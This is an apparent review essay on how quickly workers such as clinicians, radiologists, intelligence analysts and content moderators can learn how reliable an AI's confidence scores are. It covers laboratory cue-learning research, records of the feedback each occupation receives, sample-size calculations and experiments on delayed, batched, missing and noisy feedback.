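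Some of the other differences are less convincing. Seven livestock experts appeared to use 9 to 11 cues when rating 64 hypothetical pigs, but fewer than three when rating pigs in eight photographs. A regression on only eight cases can hardly detect many cues. In another study, business students weighted two features of cars differently in the two conditions, but the two sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well.

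The best evidence that sampling matters comes from research on overconfidence. Psychologists had repeatedly found that when people said they were 90% sure of a general-knowledge answer, they were right only about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that researchers had chosen too many misleading questions. For example, someone might reasonably guess that Atlanta has more inhabitants than Baltimore because it has a busier airport, but Baltimore is larger. On a selected set of questions, participants' confidence averaged 66.7% and their accuracy 52.9%. On questions about randomly drawn German cities, the averages were 70.8% and 71.7%. A later review of 130 data sets also found that average overconfidence was close to zero when the questions were representative, even after allowing for their difficulty.

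Participants had learned their cues long before they entered the laboratory, and unrepresentative questions made their sensible use of those cues look like a bias. An experimenter who tests clinicians only on cases where an AI is confidently wrong could likewise wrongly conclude that they trust its score too much, when their trust suits the cases they normally see. But the researchers varied the cases they tested people on, not the cases people had learned from, so their results give little evidence about how sampling affects the speed of learning.

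### Brehmer's pessimism and Klayman's reply

Berndt Brehmer doubted people's ability to learn even in good conditions. In a 1980 review, which Klayman quotes, he wrote that "people do not learn optimal strategies from experience", however much practice they get. He attributed this to a lack of adequate mental schemata for dealing with probability. In the experiments, people rejected correct hypotheses and often went back to ones they had already rejected. If people fail when they see every outcome immediately, they seem unlikely to succeed at work, where they see fewer outcomes and see them later.

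People can learn most of what there is to learn in a task without performing optimally, as the participants in Brehmer and Kuylenstierna's straight-line task did. A worker could similarly get most of the benefit of a confidence score without weighting it perfectly.

Klayman argued that the experiments had also made learning unnaturally hard, and listed four ways in which they differed from learning in everyday life:

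- **Linearity.** Many experiments used curved relations. Straight-line rules predict well in many natural settings, even where the true relation is not exactly straight, so people lose little by thinking in straight lines.
- **Finding cues.** Experimenters usually handed participants between one and three cues and asked them to work out the weights. In natural settings people can look for new cues, and missing a good cue generally does more harm than weighting it badly.
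- **Instructions and rewards.** Participants had to find "the right rule", and a partly correct rule often earned them little. Outside the laboratory, a better rule usually brings better results even if it is incomplete.
- **Time.** Participants had a few hours, whereas people develop real expertise over much longer periods.

Klayman's points about linearity and rewards apply well to AI confidence scores. A usable score rises with accuracy, and a worker benefits from even a rough idea of how reliable it is. The point about finding cues helps less, because the score is already on the screen. The worker still has to decide how much weight to give it, which is the part of the task that people find hard. Workers may also discover other signs of trouble, such as a type of scan the system often gets wrong. Time could help or hinder learning, since a worker may use a system for years but learn the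 outcome of only a few relevant cases.

Klayman tried to restore the natural conditions in the week-long experiment with the moving point. The 12 students did most of their learning in sessions where they arranged the shapes themselves and watched where the point stopped, and they were paid more the closer their later predictions came. In the hints that six of them wrote, better cues replaced partly valid ones over the week, and false cues, such as the pattern on a shape, remained relatively few.

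The students clearly learned from experience, but the experiment does not show why they did better than Brehmer would have expected. Klayman changed all four conditions at once and had no comparison group doing the standard task. The students could also run their own tests, whereas a moderator cannot choose which posts arrive. Most importantly, nothing in the task was random. The stopping points seemed unpredictable only until the students found the cues, so the students did not need to cope with chance, which Brehmer thought people could not do. The older finding that people can learn straight-line relations despite considerable noise is better evidence against him on that point.

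### Kind and wicked learning environments

Whether experience helps also depends on how closely it resembles the situation where people will use what they have learned. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it to predict or choose. They call the learning environment kind if the information in the two settings matches closely and wicked if it does not, and they regard a kind environment as necessary for accurate inference.

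*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an example from Hogarth's earlier work. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician did not wash between patients and so infected them, which made the predictions come true. The physician received plenty of feedback, but it was misleading. A fraud analyst who blocks every account that an AI scores above 90% could have the same problem. If the company records all blocked accounts as fraudulent, the AI will appear never to make a mistake at those scores.

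The standard laboratory task is kind because participants see every outcome and later cases come from the same source as earlier ones. Its results alone therefore cannot support a forecast about a wicked environment. A kind environment does not guarantee learning, either. Hoffman, Earle and Slovic's participants saw every outcome but learned little of the curved rule.

Nearly every workplace has some mismatch, so anyone using the distinction must decide which mismatches matter for what is being learned. If a hospital trains its staff on cases that contain far too many AI errors, the staff may greatly overestimate how often the system fails, but they could still learn correctly that outputs scored 90% are more reliable than outputs scored 70%.

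Hogarth notes that people who read about a small risk may give it too much weight, while people who learn from experience seldom encounter it and do not overweight it. A printed warning that a system occasionally fails at 99% confidence might therefore affect people differently from months of using the system, even if both give an accurate impression of how often it fails.

### The conditions for skilled intuition

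Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition, but they agreed that it should be trusted only when the environment contains sufficiently valid cues and people have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

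Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, because the signs were present and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to recognise them. Experts making long-term political forecasts, by contrast, did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this failure to the task itself, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

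They are more optimistic than Brehmer and expect people to find simple, valid cues given enough experience and rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading. They agree that people struggle with weak cues, which statistical methods detect more reliably and apply more consistently. Even with good feedback, then, workers might learn little about an AI confidence score that barely separates right outputs from wrong ones, which is another reason discrimination matters in these scores.

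Skill in one part of a job may not extend to another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. A radiologist who is excellent at reading scans may therefore be poor at judging when an AI is wrong. The radiologist may also not realise this, because people often feel confident when making judgments they have no real skill in.

These conditions are better for identifying settings where learning is unlikely than for predicting how long it will take elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, but note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples. They give no general way to calculate how much practice a new task will require. Another limit is that the conditions concern intuition, and a worker can use a score without relying on intuition. Someone who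 keeps a tally of outcomes, or consults a table of accuracy by confidence band, could use the score well without developing any feeling for when the AI is wrong.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Douglas Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, disputed the assumption behind all these arguments, that an experiment ought to resemble the situation it informs. He argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise their results directly. They may want to test whether people behave in the laboratory as a theory predicts, or to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. He also argued that artificiality can make a generalisation more convincing.

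Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought even this defence was too generous to critics, because artificial evidence may be exactly what is needed to test a theory. Suppose a road is wet and you want to know whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree are much better evidence of rain than wet streets in a nearby town, even though the streets look more like the road, because somebody could have washed the streets too.

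The uninformative dots in Li and Steyvers's experiment likewise left the score as the only possible source of improvement. If radiologists improved over several months of using an AI system, they might have learned how informative its score was, or they might have got better at reading scans.

Chow also argued that an unfamiliar setting casts doubt on a theory only if the theory gives a reason to expect the difference to matter. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982) similarly held, in *External validity is more than skin deep*, that generalisation depends on what a task means to participants and not on its surface realism. By these standards, the difference between the scans workers look at and the dots participants looked at is a weak objection. The fact that workers never learn some outcomes is a much better one, because in Li and Steyvers's model people change their beliefs only when they see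 an outcome.

Context can affect performance even when the underlying problem is the same. Hogarth describes a puzzle in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule about vowels and even numbers. Most get it wrong, but they have little difficulty when the same logical problem is about checking whether drinkers in a bar are old enough. Hogarth therefore sees abstract experiments as just a first step, since their results generalise directly only to "abstract realities".

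Mook's argument answers the criticism that cue-learning experiments are useless, but it does not justify using their numbers as forecasts. Mook and Chow contrast theory-testing with agricultural research, where an experimenter tries a fertiliser on a supposedly typical field to find out how much it will raise the yield. An employer who wants to know how long to supervise new users of an AI system is asking a similar question to the agricultural researcher's. Dhami and colleagues describe two legitimate ways to answer such questions. Researchers can sample representative cases, or they can identify the causes of a behaviour in the laboratory and then test whether the resulting model predicts what happens in the target setting. Li and Steyvers have proposed a model but have not tested its predictions in a workplace.

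### Two claims about overconfident scores

Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an overconfident score, which is enough to show that people can do so, even without a representative sample of cases. Brehmer's pessimism matters little here, because participants only needed to raise the score at which they began to trust the AI. But the score they used separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and they saw every outcome immediately. The result is a good reason to expect learning where those conditions roughly hold, but it gives no reason to expect it where workers never see the outcomes.

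"They do so within 50 cases" is a claim about what does happen, and it needs much more support. Fifty is just the length Li and Steyvers chose for their experiment. At work, the number could be far smaller or larger, depending partly on how overconfident the system is.

Suppose a worker records whether outputs scored 90% turn out to be right, and wants an 80% chance of detecting overconfidence with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. The worker needs eight outcomes if those outputs are right half the time, and nearly 80 if they are right 80% of the time. Both figures count only outputs with that score whose true outcome the worker learns, so the worker could have to handle many times more cases to collect them.

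## Records and surveys of the feedback that workers receive

A worker who needs about 80 verified outcomes may have to handle fewer than a thousand cases or more than a hundred thousand, depending on how often someone finds out the correct answer and tells the worker. Feedback differs greatly between occupations. Intelligence analysts' forecasts usually turn out clearly right or wrong, but analysts make few of them and may wait a year for the answer. Content moderators decide many cases, but often the only check on a decision is another person's reading of the same rules. Doctors can often get a definite answer, but they tend to hear about cases they already had doubts about.

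### Hospital and emergency doctors

Hospital doctors often hand a patient over to a colleague before anyone knows how the patient will fare. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring current physicians’ failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, interviewed 38 doctors at two American teaching hospitals about 618 patients they had recently taken over. The doctors had been in touch with the previous doctor about 107 of these patients (17%), and in more than half of those cases the previous doctor had made contact.

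Those 107 patients were far from a random sample. The new doctors had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan for 169 patients, and the previous doctors probably had most to learn from these cases, but the new doctors had communicated about only 50 of them. Communication depended more on whether the previous doctor had seemed uncertain or had asked to hear back. After Bowen and colleagues adjusted for both, a changed decision had no statistically detectable association with communication. A doctor who was confident and wrong might therefore hear nothing, and those are the cases that would reveal an AI system's overconfidence.

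Silence was also an unreliable sign that nothing had changed, because the new doctor had changed the diagnosis or plan for 119 (23%) of the 511 patients about whom the previous doctor heard nothing. A doctor who judged only by the messages would overestimate how often changes happened, since 47% of the patients they heard about had had a change, compared with 27% of all patients. The interviews took place about four days after the handover, so they missed any later messages, and doctors can also look up old patients in the records. The 17% therefore includes only patients discussed with a colleague within days, and doctors could eventually learn the outcomes of a larger share.

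Emergency doctors lose contact with patients even sooner, and they often share responsibility for them. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers 21,136 emergency visits in Quebec City that ended in admission, and 50.6% of them involved at least one handoff between physicians. If a hospital sent each outcome to only one doctor, some of the people who made the decisions would not receive it.

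Some emergency departments send their doctors a report when a patient they treated comes back. In *The use of outcome feedback by emergency medicine physicians*, 40 of the 81 physicians surveyed replied, and 83% of them said they frequently reviewed these reports. The reports cover only patients who return, so if an AI tool helps decide whom to send home, the doctor will learn about some patients who should have stayed but not about those who stayed unnecessarily.

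Clinicians generally want more feedback. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of German ambulance staff, 95.4% said they would use an official way of finding out the hospital's diagnosis. But clinicians may not want feedback on every case. Trainees in *Learning from Reflection on Patient Outcomes Data* wanted follow-up on only 32.9% of 958 patient encounters, and on 48.6% of those where they had been primarily responsible for the patient. With a system that supplies outcomes on request, clinicians would still have to guess which cases they could learn from.

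### Radiologists

Breast radiologists can get unusually good feedback. If they find something suspicious and the patient has a biopsy, a pathologist establishes whether it was cancer. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* valued comparing their assessments with these results. But this feedback is selective, because a cancer missed on a scan passed as normal becomes known only if it is found later and the records connect it to the scan.

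General follow-up rates for radiology are hard to find. One overall figure would hide this difference between positive and negative readings, and could also hide how much effort follow-up takes. *PARAFFIN* describes a laboratory where pathology trainees could look up the final diagnosis of any case they had worked on, but only one case at a time, and many found that this took too long.

Peer review can cover scans that the first reader called normal. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot in which radiologists reviewed 1,705 of 2,241 selected cases and the original readers received the result of each review. But peer review uses a colleague's opinion in place of the true outcome. Two radiologists can miss the same tumour, and they may be more likely to do so if both have seen the same AI output.

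Sometimes the truth remains unclear even after follow-up. *Potentially serious incidental findings on brain and body magnetic resonance imaging* reviewed research on unexpected findings in scans of apparently healthy adults. Only five studies had systematically followed people up and reported final diagnoses. They covered 234 people, and about half of the diagnoses were indeterminate. Most of the indeterminate diagnoses came from one brain-scan study in which doctors had chosen to wait and see. Common illnesses can also be ambiguous. A clinician quoted in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* noted that a clear chest X-ray does not necessarily rule out pneumonia.

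Still, organised follow-up can recover most outcomes. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* reports that questionnaires, clinical letters and telephone calls provided information on the final diagnosis for 176 of 179 people. Two doctors independently agreed on how serious the diagnosis was in 172 cases. Organisation and cost therefore probably explain much of the missing feedback in medicine.

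### Intelligence and fraud analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) has the best record of intelligence work. It includes forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to 1,943 forecasts, or about 19 a year each if all 15 worked there throughout. Some forecasts covered less than six months and others up to about a year.

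Two outside experts then determined what had happened. They could give a clear answer for 80% of the forecasts, and most of the rest were too vague. When both experts coded the same 50 forecasts, they agreed on 90%, so even the outcomes depended partly on judgment.

Intelligence analysts did not routinely learn how accurate their forecasts were. Mandel and Barnes report that intelligence organisations seldom track accuracy, and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most still did not. Analysts presumably notice when a government they expected to survive falls, but it is much harder to remember whether they gave it a 75% or a 90% chance of surviving.

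Their forecasts were nevertheless very good. When an event that happened was paired with one that did not, the one that happened had received the higher probability in about 94% of pairs, which shows that experts can be skilled without systematic feedback. But the analysts were too cautious, and apparently had not discovered this. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, with similar changes at the low end, would have cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they had derived it from, so it would probably work less well on new ones. A bias of this kind is very hard to see in 19 forecasts a year, but a unit that pools its analysts' records has a much better chance of finding it.

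The intelligence figures do not apply to fraud analysts, who get feedback differently. A customer may dispute a fraudulent payment weeks after an analyst approves it, while a wrongly blocked payment may come to light only if the customer complains. Customers' behaviour and the company's procedures affect how many outcomes analysts learn about and when. An employer would need to measure the number and the delay before predicting how quickly its analysts could learn how reliable a fraud score is.

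### Content moderators

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish figures on their moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the largest platforms report twice a year and now use a common template. The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. They are the most extensive public record of feedback in any of these occupations, but the platforms compile the figures themselves.

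TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative against breaches of its rules in those six months, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The EU's public database, to which platforms must submit individual decisions, contains only 169.2 million TikTok decisions in the same category. Of TikTok's records in the database, 91% describe fully automated decisions. For some platforms, it is unclear how much of the work people do. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

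Outside the platforms' own quality checks, users largely determine which moderation decisions are reviewed, because they choose whether to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, with 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

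TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints, roughly six for every 100 actions in its report, or nine for every 100 in the database. Successful appeals amounted to only about 3% or 4% of actions, but a moderator who saw only the results of appeals would conclude that nearly half of all decisions were wrong. The true error rate may be higher than this 3% or 4%, since many people with good grounds never appeal. These percentages are also rough, because the complaints may include some about other kinds of decision.

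People are even less likely to appeal decisions to leave a post up, because someone must first report the post and then challenge the platform's refusal to act. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals of this type, of which only nine produced a verdict. The other 144 were invalid because they did not challenge an earlier decision.

Reversing a moderation decision is also a judgment. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so there was usually no independent fact, like a biopsy result, to show which decision was right. Users who lose an appeal can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers nearly 3,000 disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content under the platforms' own rules, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. People choose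 which disputes to bring, so the rate does not represent ordinary decisions, but it suggests that reviewers often read the same rules differently.

These verdicts also come slowly, after 65 days on average, and most contain no information about the original decision. In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre Europe found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting these as reversals raises the Centre's reversal rate from 59% to 88%. Default decisions may therefore explain much of Maynard's finding that 85.5% of out-of-court disputes in late 2025 went against the platform.

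Platforms' own accuracy figures don't help much in interpreting a particular score. TikTok (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, while its report for the second half, as listed by Trujillo and colleagues, gave 91.8%. The definition of accuracy probably changed with the introduction of the common template. Facebook reported 100% accuracy to the nearest hundredth of a percent, although its systems caught only 52% of the content that broke its rules. Both figures can be true if nearly everything people post is harmless. A moderator can't work out from either figure how often a post with a score of 90% really breaks the rules.

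Platforms also check decisions that nobody has appealed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions as accurate. Moderators would have much better feedback than appeals can provide if they received the results of random checks like these, broken down by score.

### The arithmetic of few cases

In the previous section's example, a worker needed nearly 80 verified outcomes to notice that outputs scored 90% were right only 80% of the time. That test looked only for overconfidence. A two-sided test, which could also reveal underconfidence, needs slightly more. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual approximation gives

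n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

If the outputs were right 70% of the time, 24 cases would be enough to detect the difference from the displayed 90%, but if they were right 85% of the time, the worker would need 316. The calculation treats the displayed 90% as a fixed standard. A worker who ignored the displayed numbers and compared two bands from experience alone, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%, would need about 199 verified cases in each.

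The total caseload a worker needs is 86 divided by the share of cases in the score band, then by the share of those that someone verifies. If 10% of cases fall in the band and someone verifies 20% of those, the worker needs 4,300 cases. The table repeats this calculation with figures from the records above. The 10% band share, the 20% verification rate and the paces of 20 a week and 500 a day are assumptions.

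| Worker | Share in band | Share verified | Cases needed | Pace | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, assumed verification rate | 10% | 20% | 4,300 | 20 a week | 4 years |
| Clinician who relies on colleagues' messages | 10% | 17% | 5,100 | 20 a week | 5 years |
| Clinician with organised follow-up | 10% | 98% | 870 | 20 a week | 10 months |
| One intelligence analyst, if someone tracks outcomes | 10% | 80% | 1,070 | 19 a year | 56 years |
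| The whole intelligence unit, pooling its records | 10% | 80% | 1,070 | 284 a year | 4 years |
| Moderator, assumed verification rate | 10% | 20% | 4,300 | 500 a day | 9 working days |
| Moderator who relies on appeals, at TikTok's rate | 10% | 6% | 14,300 | 500 a day | 29 working days |
| Moderator who relies on appeals, at Snapchat's rate | 10% | 0.7% | 130,000 | 500 a day | 260 working days |

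Snapchat's rate comes from 130,767 complaints and 19.8 million reported actions. All the times in the table exclude the wait for the last outcomes, which could add two months for an outside appeal and up to a year for an intelligence forecast. The times also depend on the size of the band. If half of all outputs fell in the band, every time would fall to a fifth of its current value, and a single intelligence analyst would need about 11 years.

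Workers can learn from less feedback than any of these figures. A clinician might reasonably start double-checking after three bad errors in a month. But with so few cases, the clinician could easily be reacting to chance and might stop relying on an accurate score.

The calculation also assumes that the verified cases are a random sample of the band and that the verdicts are correct. If one verdict in ten were wrong at random, the worker would need about 197 verified cases instead of 86, even after correcting for that error rate. Unrepresentative cases are a worse problem, because collecting more of them does not remove the bias. A moderator relying on appeals could reach 86 verified cases within weeks and be confident in an estimated error rate many times the true one.

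### The occupations compared with the laboratory

For each disputed feature of the laboratory task, the table compares each occupation with Li and Steyvers's experiment. It separates feedback into how often it arrives, how soon it arrives, who selects the cases, and what counts as the truth.

| Setting | Cues besides the AI score | Relevant cases | Outcomes learned | Delay | Who selects the checked cases | What counts as true | Stakes |
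|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Uninformative dots | 50 in about nine minutes | All | Seconds | Nobody; every case has feedback | A fact fixed by the experimenter | Up to 50 cents |
| Hospital and emergency doctors | Symptoms, history, tests | Assumed 20 a week | 17% discussed with a colleague soon after handover; eventual share uncertain | Days or longer | Colleagues, the doctor's own requests, patients who return | Later diagnosis, sometimes ambiguous | Missed or unnecessary treatment |
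| Radiologists | The scan and the patient's history | Assumed 20 a week | Mostly positive readings, unless someone organises follow-up | Until biopsy, or until a missed disease appears | Largely the radiologist, by recommending further tests | Pathology, or a colleague's opinion | Missed disease or needless biopsy |
| Intelligence analysts | Reports and regional knowledge | About 19 forecasts a year | 80% can be scored, but most organisations do not track them | Up to about a year | Usually nobody | Events, with some judgment about vague forecasts | Poor advice to government |
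| Fraud analysts | Account and payment history | Depends on the employer | Depends on disputes and investigations | Often weeks for disputed payments | Customers and the company | A confirmed dispute or investigation | Financial loss or a blocked customer |
| Content moderators | The post, its context and the rules | Assumed 500 a day | Appeals equal to about 0.7% to 9% of actions, plus any internal checks | 65 days on average at one outside body | Mainly users who appeal, and the platform | Another reviewer's reading of the rules | Harm to users or wrongful removal |

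## Experiments with delayed, missing or noisy feedback and realistic material

Psychologists have tested several of the features that distinguish the laboratory task from work, usually by changing one at a time. Most of the experiments on delayed feedback used students and delays of seconds, whereas a clinician or analyst may wait months to learn an outcome. The results still help show which kinds of learning need prompt and complete feedback.

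### Delays of a few seconds

Research on delay comes mainly from category learning, in which people sort pictures into groups instead of predicting a number. A typical picture is a patch of parallel bars whose thickness and tilt vary from one picture to the next. In a rule-based task, people can state the rule in words, such as "thick bars are A, thin bars are B". In an information-integration task, the answer depends on thickness and tilt together, in a way that is hard to put into words.

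Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, found that delaying feedback by 2.5 to 10 seconds made no difference to rule-based learning. The delay lowered accuracy in the information-integration task because more people used simple rules that did not fit it.

They had predicted this from COVIS, a theory in which two brain systems compete to control the response. A verbal system uses working memory to invent and test rules. A procedural system gradually links each kind of picture to a response, but only if a dopamine signal arrives within the few seconds that the brain cells involved stay active.

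If COVIS is right, a ten-second feedback delay is already too long for the procedural system to learn from, so a ten-week delay can be little worse. A worker who gets outcomes late would have to learn through the verbal system, by forming a rule such as "don't trust this below 80%" and remembering it until the outcomes arrive. A confidence score suits such rules, but the worker might never develop a feel for how to combine the score with what a scan looks like.

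Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, doubted that time itself explained why delayed feedback had mainly harmed information-integration learning in earlier work. They had 130 students sort 320 patches of bars into four categories, with feedback after either half a second or five seconds. During the wait, students saw another patch of bars, which changed from trial to trial. The longer delay again mainly harmed information-integration learning. They then repeated the experiment with 80 students but showed the same cross-hatched pattern during every wait. The selective harm disappeared, although the wait was just as long.

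Seeing similar pictures during the wait may therefore harm learning more than the wait itself. The same problem could arise at work, where a radiologist waiting for a biopsy result keeps reading similar scans.

The claim that delayed feedback does not impair rule-based learning is also weakened because Dunn and colleagues excluded students who scored no better than about chance by the end. In the first experiment, they excluded 4 of the 34 students given the rule-based task with prompt feedback and 10 of the 34 given it with delayed feedback. For the information-integration task, they excluded 4 of 30 with prompt feedback and 16 of 32 with delayed feedback. Delay may have stopped some people from learning even a rule, although the difference between 4 and 10 could be due to chance.

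### Outcomes in batches

Workers often get outcomes in batches. Smith, Boomer and colleagues imitated this more closely in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*. Participants judged a block of pictures and then received all the feedback together, with the correct answers grouped and the errors grouped, so they could not tell which picture an error belonged to. They still learned rule-based categories, but not information-integration categories.

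Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, repeated the experiment with 87 students, who each judged 600 pictures. After every six pictures, students with deferred feedback heard a series of tones, high for correct answers and low for errors. Over the last 100 pictures, deferral reduced accuracy from 82% to 71% on the information-integration task, but only from 85% to 84% on a rule about one feature. Students with deferred feedback also did worse on the rule over the first 100 pictures.

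People following a rule can use batched feedback because they can test the rule against a total. They can keep the rule after hearing five high tones and one low one, or try another after three of each. Similarly, a monthly report that 94% of a moderator's decisions were correct can support or undermine a general policy, but it does not show which scores were misleading.

Edmunds and colleagues also describe a challenge to the COVIS explanation. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky found that deferred feedback harmed learning of a two-feature rule as much as it harmed information-integration learning, so the harm might depend on how much people have to remember. Edmunds and colleagues reproduced that result, but when they used Smith's original pictures, rectangles filled with dots, information-integration learning suffered more. They concluded that neither COVIS nor a single learning system easily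 explains the whole pattern.

Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delayed feedback harmed performance on rule-based tasks only when demands on working memory were high, as when people had to keep several cut-offs in mind. A worker who accepts outputs above one score, checks those in a middle band and escalates the rest also has to remember more than one cut-off, which is harder than remembering a single one.

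### Learning where to put the cut-off

Among the delay experiments, the one in Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026), *Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, is the most similar to using a confidence score. The experimenters told students which feature mattered and which way the rule ran, for example that thick bars were A, so students only had to learn the cutoff. Similarly, an AI user already expects higher scores to be better and has to learn how high is high enough.

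A 3.5-second delay before feedback slowed this learning, but an equal delay between the feedback and the next picture did not. In a second experiment, delaying feedback had no detectable effect on 34 students who had to discover which of six features mattered but did not have to learn a cut-off. Crossley and colleagues infer that delay interferes specifically with learning cut-offs.

The evidence for this is fragile. Crossley and colleagues analyzed only 42 of the 59 students in the first experiment, because they excluded the slowest learners as probably inattentive. When they included those students, the difference between the conditions disappeared. Their conclusion may still be correct, but the evidence for it depends on whether the exclusions were justified.

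Crossley and colleagues also suggest why earlier experiments found no effect of delay on simple rules. The best cut-off in those experiments was exactly midway between the two groups of pictures, and people can find a midpoint without any feedback. Li and Steyvers's experiment was similar in that the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so some participants might have found the cut-off by noticing the gap between the two sets of scores. The scores for right and wrong outputs overlapped heavily for the two language models that Steyvers and Peters examined. When scores overlap that much, there is no clear gap to notice, so workers would depend more on outcomes.

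In all these experiments, the outcomes arrived within the same session, so nobody had to remember a case over a weekend or recall a score after seeing hundreds of others. An employer could reduce the need to remember by showing the worker the original case, the score and the worker's own judgment next to the outcome. Dunn's students could not see the picture again when the feedback came. Showing workers this information seems sensible, but these experiments did not test it.

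### Outcomes that never arrive

Missing outcomes, unlike late ones, can lead people to misjudge what an AI's scores mean. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A clinician dismisses all 100. Three return with the disease, and the clinician never learns the outcomes of the other 97. If the clinician assumes those 97 were healthy, a score of 30% will seem to mean a 3% chance of disease. If the clinician counts only the known outcomes, it will seem to mean 100%, because all three of those patients were ill.

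To work out from 3 returns that 30 patients were missed, the clinician has to know that only one missed patient in ten returns. Hardly anyone at work knows that figure. Even with that knowledge, three returns out of 100 would be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 85%.

People do not necessarily make either mistake, however. In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist found that learning from selective and biased feedback did not impair performance. Participants had reconstructed their experience using their general knowledge of the task, rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw.

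One way to handle missing feedback is to fill in the outcome you expected. An employer who rejects an applicant expects that person to have done badly, and may remember the case as though that had happened. These imagined failures stop the employer from concluding that nearly everyone succeeds just because most of the people they hired did. Another way is to leave the missing outcomes blank and allow for the known cases being a biased sample. Later experiments found that people used both methods, in almost equal numbers, and relied more on remembered cases when they were unsure how the task worked.

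A person who fills in expected outcomes can make good decisions and still hold false beliefs about the score. The clinician in the example might mentally record all 100 dismissed patients as healthy, which would be wrong for 30 of them, and would have no way to find out which 30. The imagined outcomes do no harm if dismissing cases at 30% was the correct policy, but otherwise they will make a bad policy look successful.

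In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012) had participants use several cues to make yes-or-no decisions. Some learned the outcome only when they said yes, as in hiring. After 300 learning trials, they performed only slightly worse than participants who saw every outcome. They remained more cautious, saying yes less often, when half or four-fifths of the cases were truly positive. When only a fifth were positive, they took longer to reach about the same rate of yes decisions as the others. The study's simulations suggest that people were overconfident about the decisions on which they got no feedback, which would fit the idea that they assumed their rejections were correct.

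This implies that workers who see the outcome only when they act on an AI output may rely too little on a system that is usually right. The effect was small in the experiment, but participants learned the outcome every time they said yes, whereas workers may rarely learn it even for the cases they accept.

Workers can also use the AI score to guess the outcomes they don't see. A clinician who believes a displayed 30% will assume that about 30 of 100 dismissed patients were ill, which is right if the score is calibrated. Suppose the true figure is 60%. If one in ten missed patients returns, the clinician would see about six returns instead of three. Six or more returns would occur about 8% of the time even if the score were perfectly calibrated, so the clinician would have little reason to suspect it.

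Following up a random sample works much better than waiting for patients to return. If the hospital traced 20 of the 100 dismissed patients and found six of them ill, the true rate of illness would plausibly be between about 12% and 54%. That range is still wide, but the estimate no longer depends on guessing how many patients return.

### Noisy outcomes

Outcomes can also be hard to learn from because they vary so much. In *The Role of Feedback Contingency in Perceptual Category Learning*, Ashby and Vucovich (2016) call feedback weakly contingent on behaviour if it remains hard to predict even after learning is complete. For example, a worker who fully understands a confidence score of 60% will still predict wrongly for four outputs in ten.

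Psychologists ran two experiments with several cues, some of them irrelevant, and added 25% random noise to the outcomes. They then tested participants without feedback, worked out how much weight each person gave each cue, and compared this with how relevant the person said the cue was. People had only partial insight into their own judgments. In the more complex tasks, they had learned little that they could state, yet their stated beliefs still made their judgments worse.

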